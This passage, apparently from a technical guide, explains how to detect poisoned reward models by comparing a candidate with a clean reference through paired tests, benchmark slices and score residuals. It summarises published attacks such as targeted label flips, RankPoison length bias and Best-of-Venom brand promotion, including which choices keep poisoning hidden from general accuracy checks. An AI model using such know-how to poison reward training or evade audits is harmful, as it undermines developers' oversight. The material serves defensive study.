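Now suppose the two models' margins would have a correlation of 0.95 without poisoning. The variance of the paired differences is then 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.10, plus the same 0.08 from the poisoned pairs. This gives:

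n = 1.96² × 0.18 / 0.02² ≈ 1,700

The paired comparison cuts the number of audit pairs needed by a factor of nearly 12. With either number of pairs, the expected shift only just reaches the threshold, so the test would still miss the poisoning about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many pairs. Pairing also helps less when the reference resembles the candidate less closely. With a correlation of 0.8, the paired comparison needs about 4,600 pairs instead of 1,700.

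Paired differences can also reveal a bonus that cancels out in the mean. If half of the poisoned margins rise by 4 and half fall by 4, the mean difference is zero, but the variance of the differences rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The checker can interpret this increase only if they know how closely two clean models would agree.

The calculation for the mean treats the average difference as Gaussian, which is a rough approximation here because only eight or nine of the 1,700 pairs are poisoned. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models and found that paired differences in confidence were often far from Gaussian. They therefore used a permutation test, which sets its threshold by reshuffling the data.

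More audit pairs will not distinguish a small poisoning shift from the ordinary differences between training runs. A significance test checks only whether a difference is larger than the choice of audit pairs would produce by chance. Two reward models trained on the same clean data with different random seeds will usually also differ significantly if the audit set is large enough. If the mean margins of clean retrainings typically differ by 0.05 standard deviations, a poisoning shift of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from that variation, however many pairs the checker used.

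Zang and colleagues call a model unsuitable only if the change is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance chosen in advance. For a poisoning check, it makes sense to base that tolerance on how much scores vary between reward models retrained on clean data.

### What corrupted labels do to margins

Wu's experiment shows how the distribution changes when bad labels are spread across a whole dataset. It used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs about helpful and harmless conversation. Wu randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of these pairs, then trained reward models on each version using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five random seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three seeds). All the models scored the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu had not changed.

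Accuracy held up well while the mean margin fell. DeBERTa still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly when 30% of its training labels were wrong, and dropped to chance only at 50%. According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, DeBERTa lost half its mean margin at 16.3% corruption and Gemma at 32.6%.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why accuracy is so insensitive. Suppose people prefer one response with probability p, and someone swaps a fraction s of the labels at random. The labels now favour that response with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. If p is above one half, so is this value until s reaches 50%, so a model with unlimited data would still rank the pair correctly, but with a smaller margin. For p = 0.8, the margin falls from 1.39 to 1.05 at 10% corruption and to 0.49 at 30%. The formula implies that a perfectly fitted model would lose half its margin by 25% corruption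 at the latest. Gemma's margin took more corruption to halve, so real margins follow the formula only loosely.

The histograms changed in the same way. The clean models' margins had a clear positive peak and a longer tail on the right. As corruption increased, the distribution moved towards zero and became symmetric. The share of confident correct rankings fell from 39.0% with clean labels to almost none at 50% corruption. Confident wrong rankings did not become more common, so the random swaps made the models unsure but did not teach them the opposite preferences.

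Wu also measured how visible the damage was in DeBERTa. The effect size in the table is the mean paired difference in margins divided by the standard deviation of those differences. McNemar's test uses the pairs that only one of two models ranks correctly to check whether one model ranks significantly more of them correctly than the other. Wu ran it on 25 combinations of a clean and a corrupted model.

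| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Paired effect size | Comparisons in which McNemar's test found a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.42 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.45 | 100% |

With an effect size of 0.36, about 30 paired margins are enough to reach the 5% threshold, compared with 1,700 in the constructed example of narrow poisoning. The effect size hardly grows beyond that as corruption worsens, because the differences become more variable as well as larger on average. It is therefore good for detecting corruption, but the mean margin is a better guide to severity.

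These results do not include a false alarm rate because Wu did not report the same tests on pairs of clean models. The effect size at 10% corruption varied little between seeds, with a standard error of 0.016, which suggests that ordinary variation is small compared with the effect. Wu also notes that developers normally have neither several retrained models nor a reference they know is clean.

Corruption also strengthened the link between score and length. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.22 at 10% corruption and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15 as the scores bunched together, but the rank correlation reached 0.39, so even a model trained on meaningless labels ordered responses partly by length. If a candidate favours long responses more than the reference does, careless labelling could be the cause as easily as an attack that targets length.

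In a separate condition, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both kinds of model. For DeBERTa, the first method changed the ranking of 23% of test pairs and the second changed 40%, close to the 44% from randomly swapping half the labels. This is surprising because a false label produces a larger gradient on a pair that the model already ranks confidently. Wu's explanation is that pairs with small margins contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. An attacker could exploit this, since a reviewer would have trouble judging whether the label on such a pair is wrong.

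The labelers may not notice a swap either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses and then, in 200 trials, presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the swap in only 9% of those trials.

A corrupted reward model can also appear to work well when judged by its own scores. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from larger and larger groups. With 50% corruption, a clean reward model scored the selected responses no better than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the groups grew.

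Even the mildest condition swapped about 16,000 labels across every topic in the dataset. The experiment supports using margin histograms to find widespread damage, but it does not show that they would reveal a few hundred planted pairs about one company.

### Two kinds of reward histogram

Many papers on poisoning contain reward histograms that look like the ones in this check but measure something else. Sanderson and colleagues, following Rando and Tramèr, trained policies on poisoned data, then used a clean reward model to score their answers to harmful requests with and without the trigger. When the attack worked, answers to prompts with the trigger scored lower, and the two histograms separated.

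The histograms in those figures show one reward model's scores for different sets of text, so a gap between them reflects a change in the policy's behaviour. The check described here instead compares the scores that different reward models give to the same text. A clear gap in a published figure therefore does not mean that the poisoned reward model's scores would have looked unusual before reinforcement learning.

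### No published error rates

No published study appears to have reported how often comparing a candidate's histogram with a reference's misses poisoned models or flags clean ones. The closest recommendation is in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey that advises developers to track score distributions during reinforcement learning and after deployment, and to look for examples with unusually high rewards that independent checks do not support. The survey gives no error rates for either practice.

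Researchers in related fields have tested similar methods. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) uses KS and Wasserstein distances to detect when a company gives a fairness auditor a manipulated sample of its data. It draws many honest samples from the original data to measure how large the distances get by chance. A poisoning check would need reward models retrained on clean data instead of these samples, and those take much more compute to produce.

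*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents DistScan, which looks for backdoors in object detectors by checking for shifts in the distribution of their predictions. DistScan's area under the ROC curve was at least 0.91 in every main setting and averaged 0.87 across 360 models in 18 further settings. This measure is the probability that DistScan gives a random backdoored model a higher alarm score than a random clean one. A shift in outputs can therefore reveal a backdoor in some systems, but these figures do not carry over to reward models, because object detectors make many predictions per image and attacks on them work differently.

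Such error rates can easily mislead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a detector that examines model weights, and set its alarm threshold using clean models that all shared one training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate then exceeded the threshold by 5% and 6%. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. A histogram check with a threshold based on a single recipe could fail in the same way, because changing the learning rate can also change the size of a reward model's margins.

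## Comparing results category by category

Dividing the audit set into slices can reveal damage that an overall histogram dilutes. If poisoning changes 50 margins in an audit set of 10,000 pairs, the KS distance for the whole set can't exceed 0.005. But if all 50 pairs belong to one slice of 100, half of that slice has changed, and the damage is easy to see. For this to work, the checker needs to have chosen a slice that contains the damage and has enough labelled pairs to measure it.

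### Ready-made categories

Public benchmarks are a convenient source of slices because they come with labels and categories. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 preference pairs in 23 subsets, grouped into four categories.

| Category | Subsets | Pairs | What the pairs compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5 | 358 | Clearly better and worse answers to open-ended requests |
| Chat Hard | 6 | 456 | Good answers and answers that look good but miss the point of the prompt |
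| Safety | 5 | 740 | Refusals and compliant answers, to both harmful and harmless requests |
| Reasoning | 7 | 1,431 | Correct and faulty maths solutions and computer code |

A category's score is usually the share of its pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. Reasoning is an exception because its 447 maths pairs count for as much in total as its 984 code pairs. Each maths pair therefore has 2.2 times the weight of a code pair, so a checker should score the two sets separately. The maths pairs also compare reference answers with faulty answers from language models, so a reward model might score well partly by recognising writing style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, notes that RewardBench's creators acknowledge possible spurious correlations in the reasoning subsets.

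RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, divides its 1,865 prompts into Factuality (475), Precise Instruction Following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495) and Ties (102). Outside Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the correct response above all three, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of the 50% it would give with pairs of responses. This format suits a poisoning check because a bonus on any one wrong response can make the model fail the item.

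The accuracy formulas below don't apply to the Ties category. Each of its prompts has several equally good answers, as in "Name a colour of the rainbow." The score combines two tests: whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the score gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the gap among the correct ones.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added a control for style. Its statistics table lists 129 prompts for Chat (the text gives 183), 441 for Safety, 529 for Math and 228 for Code. Each prompt has a correct and a wrong response, and each response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine results per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which the styles match, "hard" accuracy on the three in which the wrong response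 has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy on the three in which the correct response does.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

The best overall model in their 2024 comparison, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy comparisons and only 46.6% on hard ones. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) later raised the best average to 83.9%, but with a model that writes out a judgement of two responses. The checks here need a single score for each response, so the 2024 results are a closer guide to how a candidate might behave.

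### Measuring the change in one slice

For each slice, the checker calculates both models' accuracy and mean margin, then subtracts the reference model's figures from the candidate's. Before comparing margins, it divides each model's margins by their standard deviation across the whole audit set. Dividing by the slice's own standard deviation could hide the effect of poisoning. If poisoning halved every margin in the slice, it would also halve that standard deviation, and the scaled margins would stay the same.

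The next step is to ask how large a difference could arise from the choice of test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n pairs, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

As in the overall comparison, pairing the two models' results gives a more precise test. The standard error then comes from the difference on each pair:

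paired SE = standard deviation of the differences / √n

It works for margins as well as for accuracy. For accuracy, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. If the candidate fails b pairs that the reference ranked correctly, and ranks correctly c pairs that the reference failed, McNemar's test reduces to:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is the fall divided by its standard error. By chance alone, z is beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, and beyond 5 less than once in a million times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, since it requires nothing extra.

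A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Suppose a slice has 100 pairs, the size of RewardBench's subset of dangerous requests. The reference model's margins average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Poisoning lowers the average margin by 0.5 without changing the standard deviation, and the two models' margins have a correlation of 0.9. If the margins follow a bell curve, accuracy falls from 89.4% to 79.8%.

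| What the checker compares | Expected change, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, treating the models as independent | 1.9 |
| Accuracy, paired | 2.8 |
| Mean margin, paired | 9.3 |

Accuracy changes only when a margin changes sign, so the mean margin can reveal shifts that accuracy misses. This matters most when a benchmark has become easy. Malik and colleagues found that a recent Skywork model scored 98.4% on Focus. Its margins there could shrink a good deal before its accuracy changed. Accuracy is still worth reporting because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and is easier to interpret.

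Items that resemble one another make these standard errors too small. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which contains the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and allowing for the repetition gave 1.62. RewardBench's code pairs have the same problem because they cover 164 tasks in six programming languages. If a reward model always ranked all six versions of a task the same way, the 984 pairs would contain no more information than 164, and the true standard error would be about 2.4 times the one calculated by treating the pairs as independent. The nine comparisons per prompt in RM-Bench also overlap. A simple remedy is to average the differences within each task or prompt and treat each average as one item.

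Small slices can reveal only large changes. The table shows roughly how large a measured fall in accuracy must be to reach the 5% threshold, assuming the two models' results are independent and both have the true accuracy shown. Pairing the results usually lowers these figures.

| Slice | Items | Accuracy | Fall needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, dangerous requests | 100 | 90% | 8.3 |
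| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 45% | 10.9 |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 183 | 70% | 9.4 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 358 | 90% | 4.4 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 740 | 90% | 3.1 |

A checker who tests all 23 RewardBench subsets at the 5% level should expect about one to cross the threshold by chance, so testing many subsets calls for a stricter threshold.

### What targeted label flips did to Safety and Chat

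Shi and colleagues ran the clearest published test of slice comparison, although they designed it to study an attack. They trained reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, retrained, and measured accuracy on RewardBench's Safety and Chat categories. They chose the labels to flip at random, by the size of a reward model's margins, or with their own method, SAFER, which estimates how strongly each pair reinforces safe behaviour.

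Each cell below gives Safety accuracy, then Chat accuracy, in per cent. Without any flips, the 1B model scored 92.30 and 89.39, and the 3B model scored 94.86 and 89.11.

| Model and choice of labels | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 2.5% flipped | 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 93.24 / 91.90 | 91.89 / 89.94 | 92.03 / 88.27 | 92.84 / 84.08 |
| 1B, by margin | 89.86 / 88.83 | 86.08 / 79.61 | 82.03 / 63.69 | 77.70 / 57.54 |
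| 1B, SAFER | 83.11 / 89.11 | 79.73 / 89.11 | 78.11 / 87.71 | 71.76 / 91.34 |
| 3B, random | 94.73 / 90.22 | 94.46 / 91.90 | 93.92 / 89.11 | 93.92 / 84.64 |
| 3B, by margin | 93.24 / 86.59 | 92.97 / 81.56 | 87.84 / 69.27 | 81.08 / 54.47 |
| 3B, SAFER | 86.89 / 90.78 | 84.19 / 91.06 | 82.16 / 90.78 | 75.14 / 90.50 |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels (about 510 pairs) with SAFER lowered the 1B model's Safety accuracy from 92.30% to 83.11%, or from 683 to 615 correctly ranked pairs out of 740. Chat accuracy fell from 89.39% to 89.11%, a difference of one pair out of 358.

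The standard error of Safety accuracy is 0.98 points for the clean model and 1.38 for the poisoned model, which gives a standard error of 1.69 for the difference. The drop of 9.19 points is therefore about 5.4 standard errors. The 3B model's drop of 7.97 points is also about 5.4 standard errors.

These figures treat the two models' results as independent because the tables don't include results for individual pairs. The totals still limit what a paired test could have found. The clean 1B model failed 57 Safety pairs, so the poisoned model can have passed at most 57 that the clean one failed, and failed at most 125 that the clean one passed. McNemar's test would give a z between 5.0 and 8.2, so a developer comparing these two models would have seen the damage in any case.

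Some versions of the attack were less visible. Shi and colleagues repeated the 1B experiment with 12 other settings of their selection method. At 0.5%, Safety fell by 1.2 to 8.9 points, so the main result was the largest fall of the 13. The smallest fall was less than one standard error. At 5%, Safety fell by at least 12 points with every setting.

Chat accuracy in those runs also varied across the 12 other settings, none of which was meant to affect it, ranging from 87.71% to 93.30% with 0.5% of labels flipped. Each setting flipped different pairs, so this range doesn't isolate the variation from retraining alone, but it suggests that differences of a few points in Chat deserve little attention. The tables have no error bars or results for clean models retrained with other seeds.

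### Uneven changes without a targeted attack

Flipping 5% of the labels at random lowered the 1B model's Chat accuracy by 5.3 points, from 320 correct pairs to 301, while its Safety accuracy rose by half a point. The fall in Chat is about 2.1 standard errors if the results are independent, and a paired test would give somewhere between 1.9 and 4.4. The 3B model's Chat accuracy also fell, by 4.5 points, so the effect probably isn't due to chance. A checker who saw only these results might suspect an attack on chat, although Shi and colleagues had spread the false labels evenly. Chat accuracy may have fallen because all the training pairs were about safety. The models would then have learned to judge ordinary chat only indirectly, and noise could disturb that ability more easily.

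The category that falls may also differ from the one an attacker intended. In another run, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini's ratings to choose which labels to flip. With 5% flipped, the Safety score hardly changed, at 91.89%, but Chat fell from 89.39% to 76.82%, a drop of about 4.6 standard errors. Choosing flips by margin lowered both scores and brought Chat close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

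Ordinary changes to the training method can produce similar shifts without any false labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same base model on the same prompts and responses but with different loss functions. One used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, and another used a variant that requires a wider score margin when annotators expressed a stronger preference. They also tuned the learning rate for each model.

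| Loss | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Variant with wider margins | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |

If a developer's reference model was trained with the variant loss and the candidate with the ordinary loss, Safety would fall by 4.1 points and Reasoning would rise by 3.1. The Safety drop is about 3.0 standard errors, well past the usual threshold. The checker can avoid much of the risk of mistaking such differences for poisoning by comparing models trained with the same recipe.

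Uneven scores across categories in a single reward model are even weaker evidence of poisoning. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests reward models on several dimensions of preference, found none that ranked high on all of them. The paper suggests that training data often concentrates on some dimensions and neglects others. A candidate that is strong on safety and weak on maths may have learned from a lot of safety data, so its change from the reference is more informative.

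### Opposite movements within a category

A category's average can stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions. RewardBench's Safety category, for example, tests for two opposite mistakes. In 490 of its pairs, the request is harmful and the correct response refuses, while in the other 250, the request only sounds dangerous and the correct response helps.

Suppose poisoning makes a reward model less favourable to refusals of every kind. It will make more mistakes on the harmful requests and fewer on the harmless ones:

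| Part of Safety | Pairs | Reference | Candidate | Change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 490 | 92.0% | 87.0% | −24.5 |
| Should respond | 250 | 80.0% | 89.8% | +24.5 |
| Whole category | 740 | 87.9% | 87.9% | 0 |

The table gives expected numbers, so they include half pairs. The 5-point fall in the larger part exactly cancels the 9.8-point rise in the smaller one. Taken separately, the changes are about 2.6 and 3.1 standard errors, so both would stand out.

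This case is realistic because an attacker who wants a policy to comply with harmful requests has good reason to make refusals score lower. The checker should report accuracy on harmful and harmless requests separately, along with the gap between them. In the example, accuracy on harmful requests starts 12 points higher than on harmless ones and ends 2.8 points lower.

The published figures for SAFER may obscure something similar, because they include only the total for Safety. The 1B model lost a net 68 pairs at 0.5%. Its accuracy on harmful requests fell by 13.9 points if its accuracy on harmless ones stayed the same, and by more if that accuracy improved.

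Liu and colleagues split their Safety prompts in the same way, into 284 that call for refusal and 157 that call for an answer. RewardBench 2 is less useful here because, according to Malik and colleagues, each of its Safety items combines one response that declines with three that comply. A reward model that favoured refusal for every prompt would therefore score well on these items.

Averages across styles can hide opposite changes too. If a candidate gains 6 points on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and loses 6 on the hard ones, its overall average stays the same, but the gap between its easy and hard accuracy shows that its preference for elaborate answers has grown.

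### Slicing by length

RewardBench's and RewardBench 2's main categories describe what a prompt is about or which skill it tests. They can miss poisoning that targets a property of the response, such as length, the best-studied example. RankPoison, a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues, flips labels to favour longer answers. Grouping results by response length can reveal this poisoning even when it barely shows in a safety score.

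The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels, then measured how often the reward model scored the safer response higher (safety accuracy) and how often it scored the longer response higher, whichever was better (which they call length accuracy). Their comparison attack flipped labels chosen at random from pairs in which the shorter response had been preferred.

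| Reward model | Longer response scores higher | Safer response scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.52% | 69.92% |
| Random choice among suitable pairs | 46.06% | 69.86% |
| RankPoison | 50.17% | 68.95% |

RankPoison lowered safety accuracy by less than one percentage point and raised the preference for longer responses by 8.65 points. If a checker treats the models' results as independent, the fall in accuracy would need about 17,000 test pairs to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the rise in length preference would need about 250.

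A reward model that prefers the longer response 50.17% of the time looks suspicious only when compared with the clean model, which usually preferred the shorter one. The change was also large enough to affect reinforcement learning. After PPO, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned policy's answer was longer than the clean policy's for 73% of test prompts.

Another pair of changes partly cancels out in the overall accuracy. If both measures come from the same test pairs, and few pairs have responses of equal length, simple algebra shows that the poisoned model gained correct rankings equal to 3.8% of the whole test set where the safer response was longer, and lost 4.8% where it was shorter. A checker can measure this directly by calculating accuracy separately for the two groups.

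RankPoison kept its effect on safety small partly by using a clean reward model to avoid the most disruptive flips. Safety accuracy fell to 65.76% without this filtering step, and to 65.40% with a separate harmfulness classifier as the filter. An attack made without access to a similar reward model might therefore be easier to detect in the Safety slice as well. The length slice would have shown the attack in all three cases, with the longer response winning at least 50% of the time. It would also have shown the attack after the one defence tested, which removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss and left the longer response winning 49.45% of the time.

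Surface features other than length are also worth measuring. Wang and colleagues also flipped labels to favour exclamation marks, and the resulting policy used them in 76.31% of its responses, compared with 1.70% for the clean policy. Formatting, lists, emoji and opening phrases are easy to count, so a checker can add a slice for each without collecting new labels.

### Other slices worth adding

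The form of the prompt can matter as much as the response. When RankPoison targeted questions beginning with "How", safety accuracy fell from 70.97% to 60.15% on those questions but rose slightly, from 69.72% to 70.09%, on all other prompts. The clean model's results imply that "How" questions made up nearly a fifth of the test pairs, so overall safety accuracy would have fallen by less than two points. Grouping prompts by their first word would have exposed the attack, because "How" is common in ordinary questions. Grouping doesn't expose an unusual trigger, because ordinary test prompts don't contain it. In the tests reported in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a public reward model with the "SUDO" backdoor still scored higher on Safety (71.8%) than on any other RewardBench 2 domain.

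Language is an obvious category to compare, since a developer may have few staff who can review labels in a given language. The main obstacle is sample size. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes Frick and colleagues' human-labelled test set, which covers more than 121 languages. English has 8,842 pairs, Chinese 1,823, Russian 1,779, German 568, Korean 338 and Japanese 321. Those six account for most of the 16,038 pairs and leave an average of about 20 for each of the others. If both models are right about 70% of the time, Japanese accuracy must fall by about 7 points to reach the 5% threshold in an unpaired test. With 20 pairs, it would have to fall by about 28 points. A developer who cares about a language with few pairs should collect more or group related languages together.

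Topics raise a similar problem because nobody can list them all. A classifier can sort prompts into broad subjects such as medicine, law or politics, and the checker can add subjects that would attract an attacker. Narrower topics concentrate the damage but leave fewer pairs for measuring it. For example, dividing 740 Safety pairs evenly among ten topics gives 74 each. If accuracy on a topic started at 90%, it would have to fall by nearly 10 points to reach the threshold for an unpaired comparison.

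To compare results by data source, the developer must set aside some pairs from each supplier before training. The results can mislead because a poisoned source's held-out pairs also contain poisoned labels. Suppose 5% of a source's pairs have false labels. Both models agree with 75% of the honest labels, but the reference agrees with only 25% of the false ones and the candidate with 90%. The candidate's accuracy is then 75.8% and the reference's is 72.5%, so poisoning appears as an improvement. A candidate that has learned a source's legitimate habits also scores higher on that source. To tell the two apart, trusted staff can relabel a sample of the pairs on which the candidate agrees with the supplied label and the reference does not.

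Individual annotators of crowdsourced data usually contribute too few pairs to form a slice. Frick and colleagues' test set, for example, averages fewer than three pairs per person. Grouping annotators by recruitment date, agency or payment account gives larger slices and might catch several accounts controlled by one attacker.

Projects with paid annotators have more data to check. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs independently, so a checker with similar data could compare each person's labels with their colleagues' labels as well as with the two reward models' scores. Disagreement alone is a poor sign of dishonesty, since agreement between their annotators was only moderate, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarded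 pairs on which even those differed widely. This filtering also limits the influence of a single dishonest annotator, but several could still get around it by coordinating their judgements.

Some of the prompts and categories used in the comparison should stay private. An attacker can run RewardBench on a test model as easily as a developer can, and adjust the poisoned data until scores in the public categories look normal. This is much harder with prompts and categories that only the developer has seen.

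## Finding narrow content that is scored unusually high

An attacker could promote any of thousands of companies, politicians or causes, so nobody can prepare a labelled slice for each one. A checker can instead look for individual responses that the candidate scores much higher than the reference's scores would predict, then work out what those responses have in common.

### The procedure

1. Score every response in the audit set with both models, and centre each model's scores within each prompt.
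2. Fit a slope b that predicts the candidate's centred scores from the reference's.
3. Compute each residual as the candidate's centred score minus b times the reference's centred score.
4. Divide the residuals by their standard deviation and rank them.
5. Group the responses at the top of the ranking by the words, names, topics or meanings they share.
6. Read the groups.

Suppose b is 0.9 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3. If a response has a centred score of 0.5 from the reference and 2.1 from the candidate, its residual is 2.1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.65, or 5.5 standard deviations. A few extreme residuals can inflate the standard deviation, which makes them look less extreme. A safer estimate of the standard deviation is 1.48 times the median absolute residual, because a few very large residuals hardly change it.

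For the grouping step, the checker can count how often each word or name appears among the top 100 residuals and among the rest. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text for features that separate two groups in this way. It compared the chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench 2 and found that the strongest feature in Safety was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. In Focus, length and formatting dominated, and nine of the top ten features were not words, so counting words alone would have missed them. Counting words would also miss a political theme that each response expresses in different words, so the checker should also cluster the responses by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

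The bottom of the ranking is worth examining in the same way. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) points out that flipping labels on a chosen topic can make its scores either too high or too low. If a company flipped labels to harm a competitor, the affected content would appear among the most negative residuals.

### Why disagreement says more than a high score

A list of the candidate's highest-scoring responses is much less useful. Most of them score highly because they are good, and others because of harmless quirks. In one small model that Christian and colleagues tested, the top answers to the question about the greatest thing ever included "sonder", an obscure word that a writer coined in 2012, and nobody has suggested that an attacker caused this.

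Reward models also share some biases that don't come from an attack. *CHARM* (2025) compared the average reward scores of language models' answers to 805 questions with human voters' rankings of those models. The reward models overvalued some of the language models, notably ones trained with preference optimisation. If the candidate and the reference share such a bias, it largely drops out of the residual.

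Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement between two reward models to find faults. They trained a policy to write responses that the target model scored highly and a second model scored very low. They attacked three leading reward models this way, and human judges confirmed that in 79% to 100% of the sampled attacks, the target model had scored the worse response higher. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation.

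They also found that disagreement tracked quality much more strongly when it was large. Its correlation with quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from their adversarial policy, where the models disagreed much more. A checker should therefore ignore small residuals on individual responses and concentrate on the extremes. An extreme residual means that one of the models is probably wrong, but not necessarily poisoned, since these three reward models had serious faults without any known poisoning.

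### How large the signal was in Best-of-Venom

Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) published the clearest measurements of how far poisoning can move the scores of promoted content. They chose six targets (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) and tried to promote either positive or negative mentions of each. They had the language model PaLM 2 rewrite preferred replies to mention the target in the intended tone.

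Most of the added pairs labelled such a planted reply as better than the original rejected reply. Others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone. The researchers added 2,000 pairs to about 44,000 from HH-RLHF (4.6%), and 3,500 to about 349,000 from SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers (1%). They then trained reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Test | Clean model | Poisoned models, average |
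|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: accuracy on ordinary pairs | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| HH-RLHF: planted reply beats the preferred reply | 22.2% | 87.8% |
| SHP: accuracy on ordinary pairs | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| SHP: planted reply beats the preferred reply | 64.7% | 89.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs showed no sign of the attack. But on HH-RLHF, the planted replies went from usually losing to usually winning, even though the training data never compared them directly with the preferred replies.

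On SHP, the clean model already favoured the planted replies, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote more polished text than Reddit users. Without the clean model as a reference, we could not tell how much of the poisoned models' 89.8% came from poisoning.

These percentages also give a rough size for the residuals. If margins follow a bell curve with the same spread in both models, a rise from 22.2% to 87.8% corresponds to a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations. If the two models' margins would otherwise correlate at 0.95, the residuals' standard deviation is √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31 times that of the margins, so the shift is about six residual standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about three.

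The poisoned HH-RLHF models had learned to reward the tone the attacker wanted as well as the name. Replies that mentioned the target in the opposite tone still scored below the preferred reply in 78.7% of comparisons, almost the same as the clean model's 77.8%. Averaging scores over all mentions of a company would therefore dilute the signal, so a checker should separate positive mentions from negative ones.

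The bonus also spread to similar names. When the researchers replaced each target with a related one, such as Coca Cola with Pepsi, the share of wins on HH-RLHF fell from 87.8% to 63.8%. The size of the drop varied widely by target. For positive mentions, replacing "refugees" with "migrants" lowered the share only from 95.4% to 91.4%, while replacing Antifa with FARC lowered it from 94.0% to 55.7%. If several soft drinks appear among the top residuals, the attacker may have targeted just one.

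An attacker could try to stay hidden by planting a weaker preference, but the attack may then fail. With one exception, it succeeded in changing the final language model only when the poisoned reward model preferred the planted reply in at least 82.8% of comparisons. Those experiments used three rounds of best-of-32 selection. A weaker preference might be enough in a longer run, or with an algorithm such as GRPO that can amplify small bonuses.

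Later studies of promoted content mostly measure the finished language model. *PoisonBench* (2024) poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF to promote Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues studied false claims that an ordinary user could spread through upvotes and downvotes. In a preliminary test, they inserted the false examples directly into a 2,000-example training set, where they made up 10% of the data. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. This confirms that general tests can miss narrow poisoning. However, they trained the language model directly on the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model's residuals would look like.

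### A worked example

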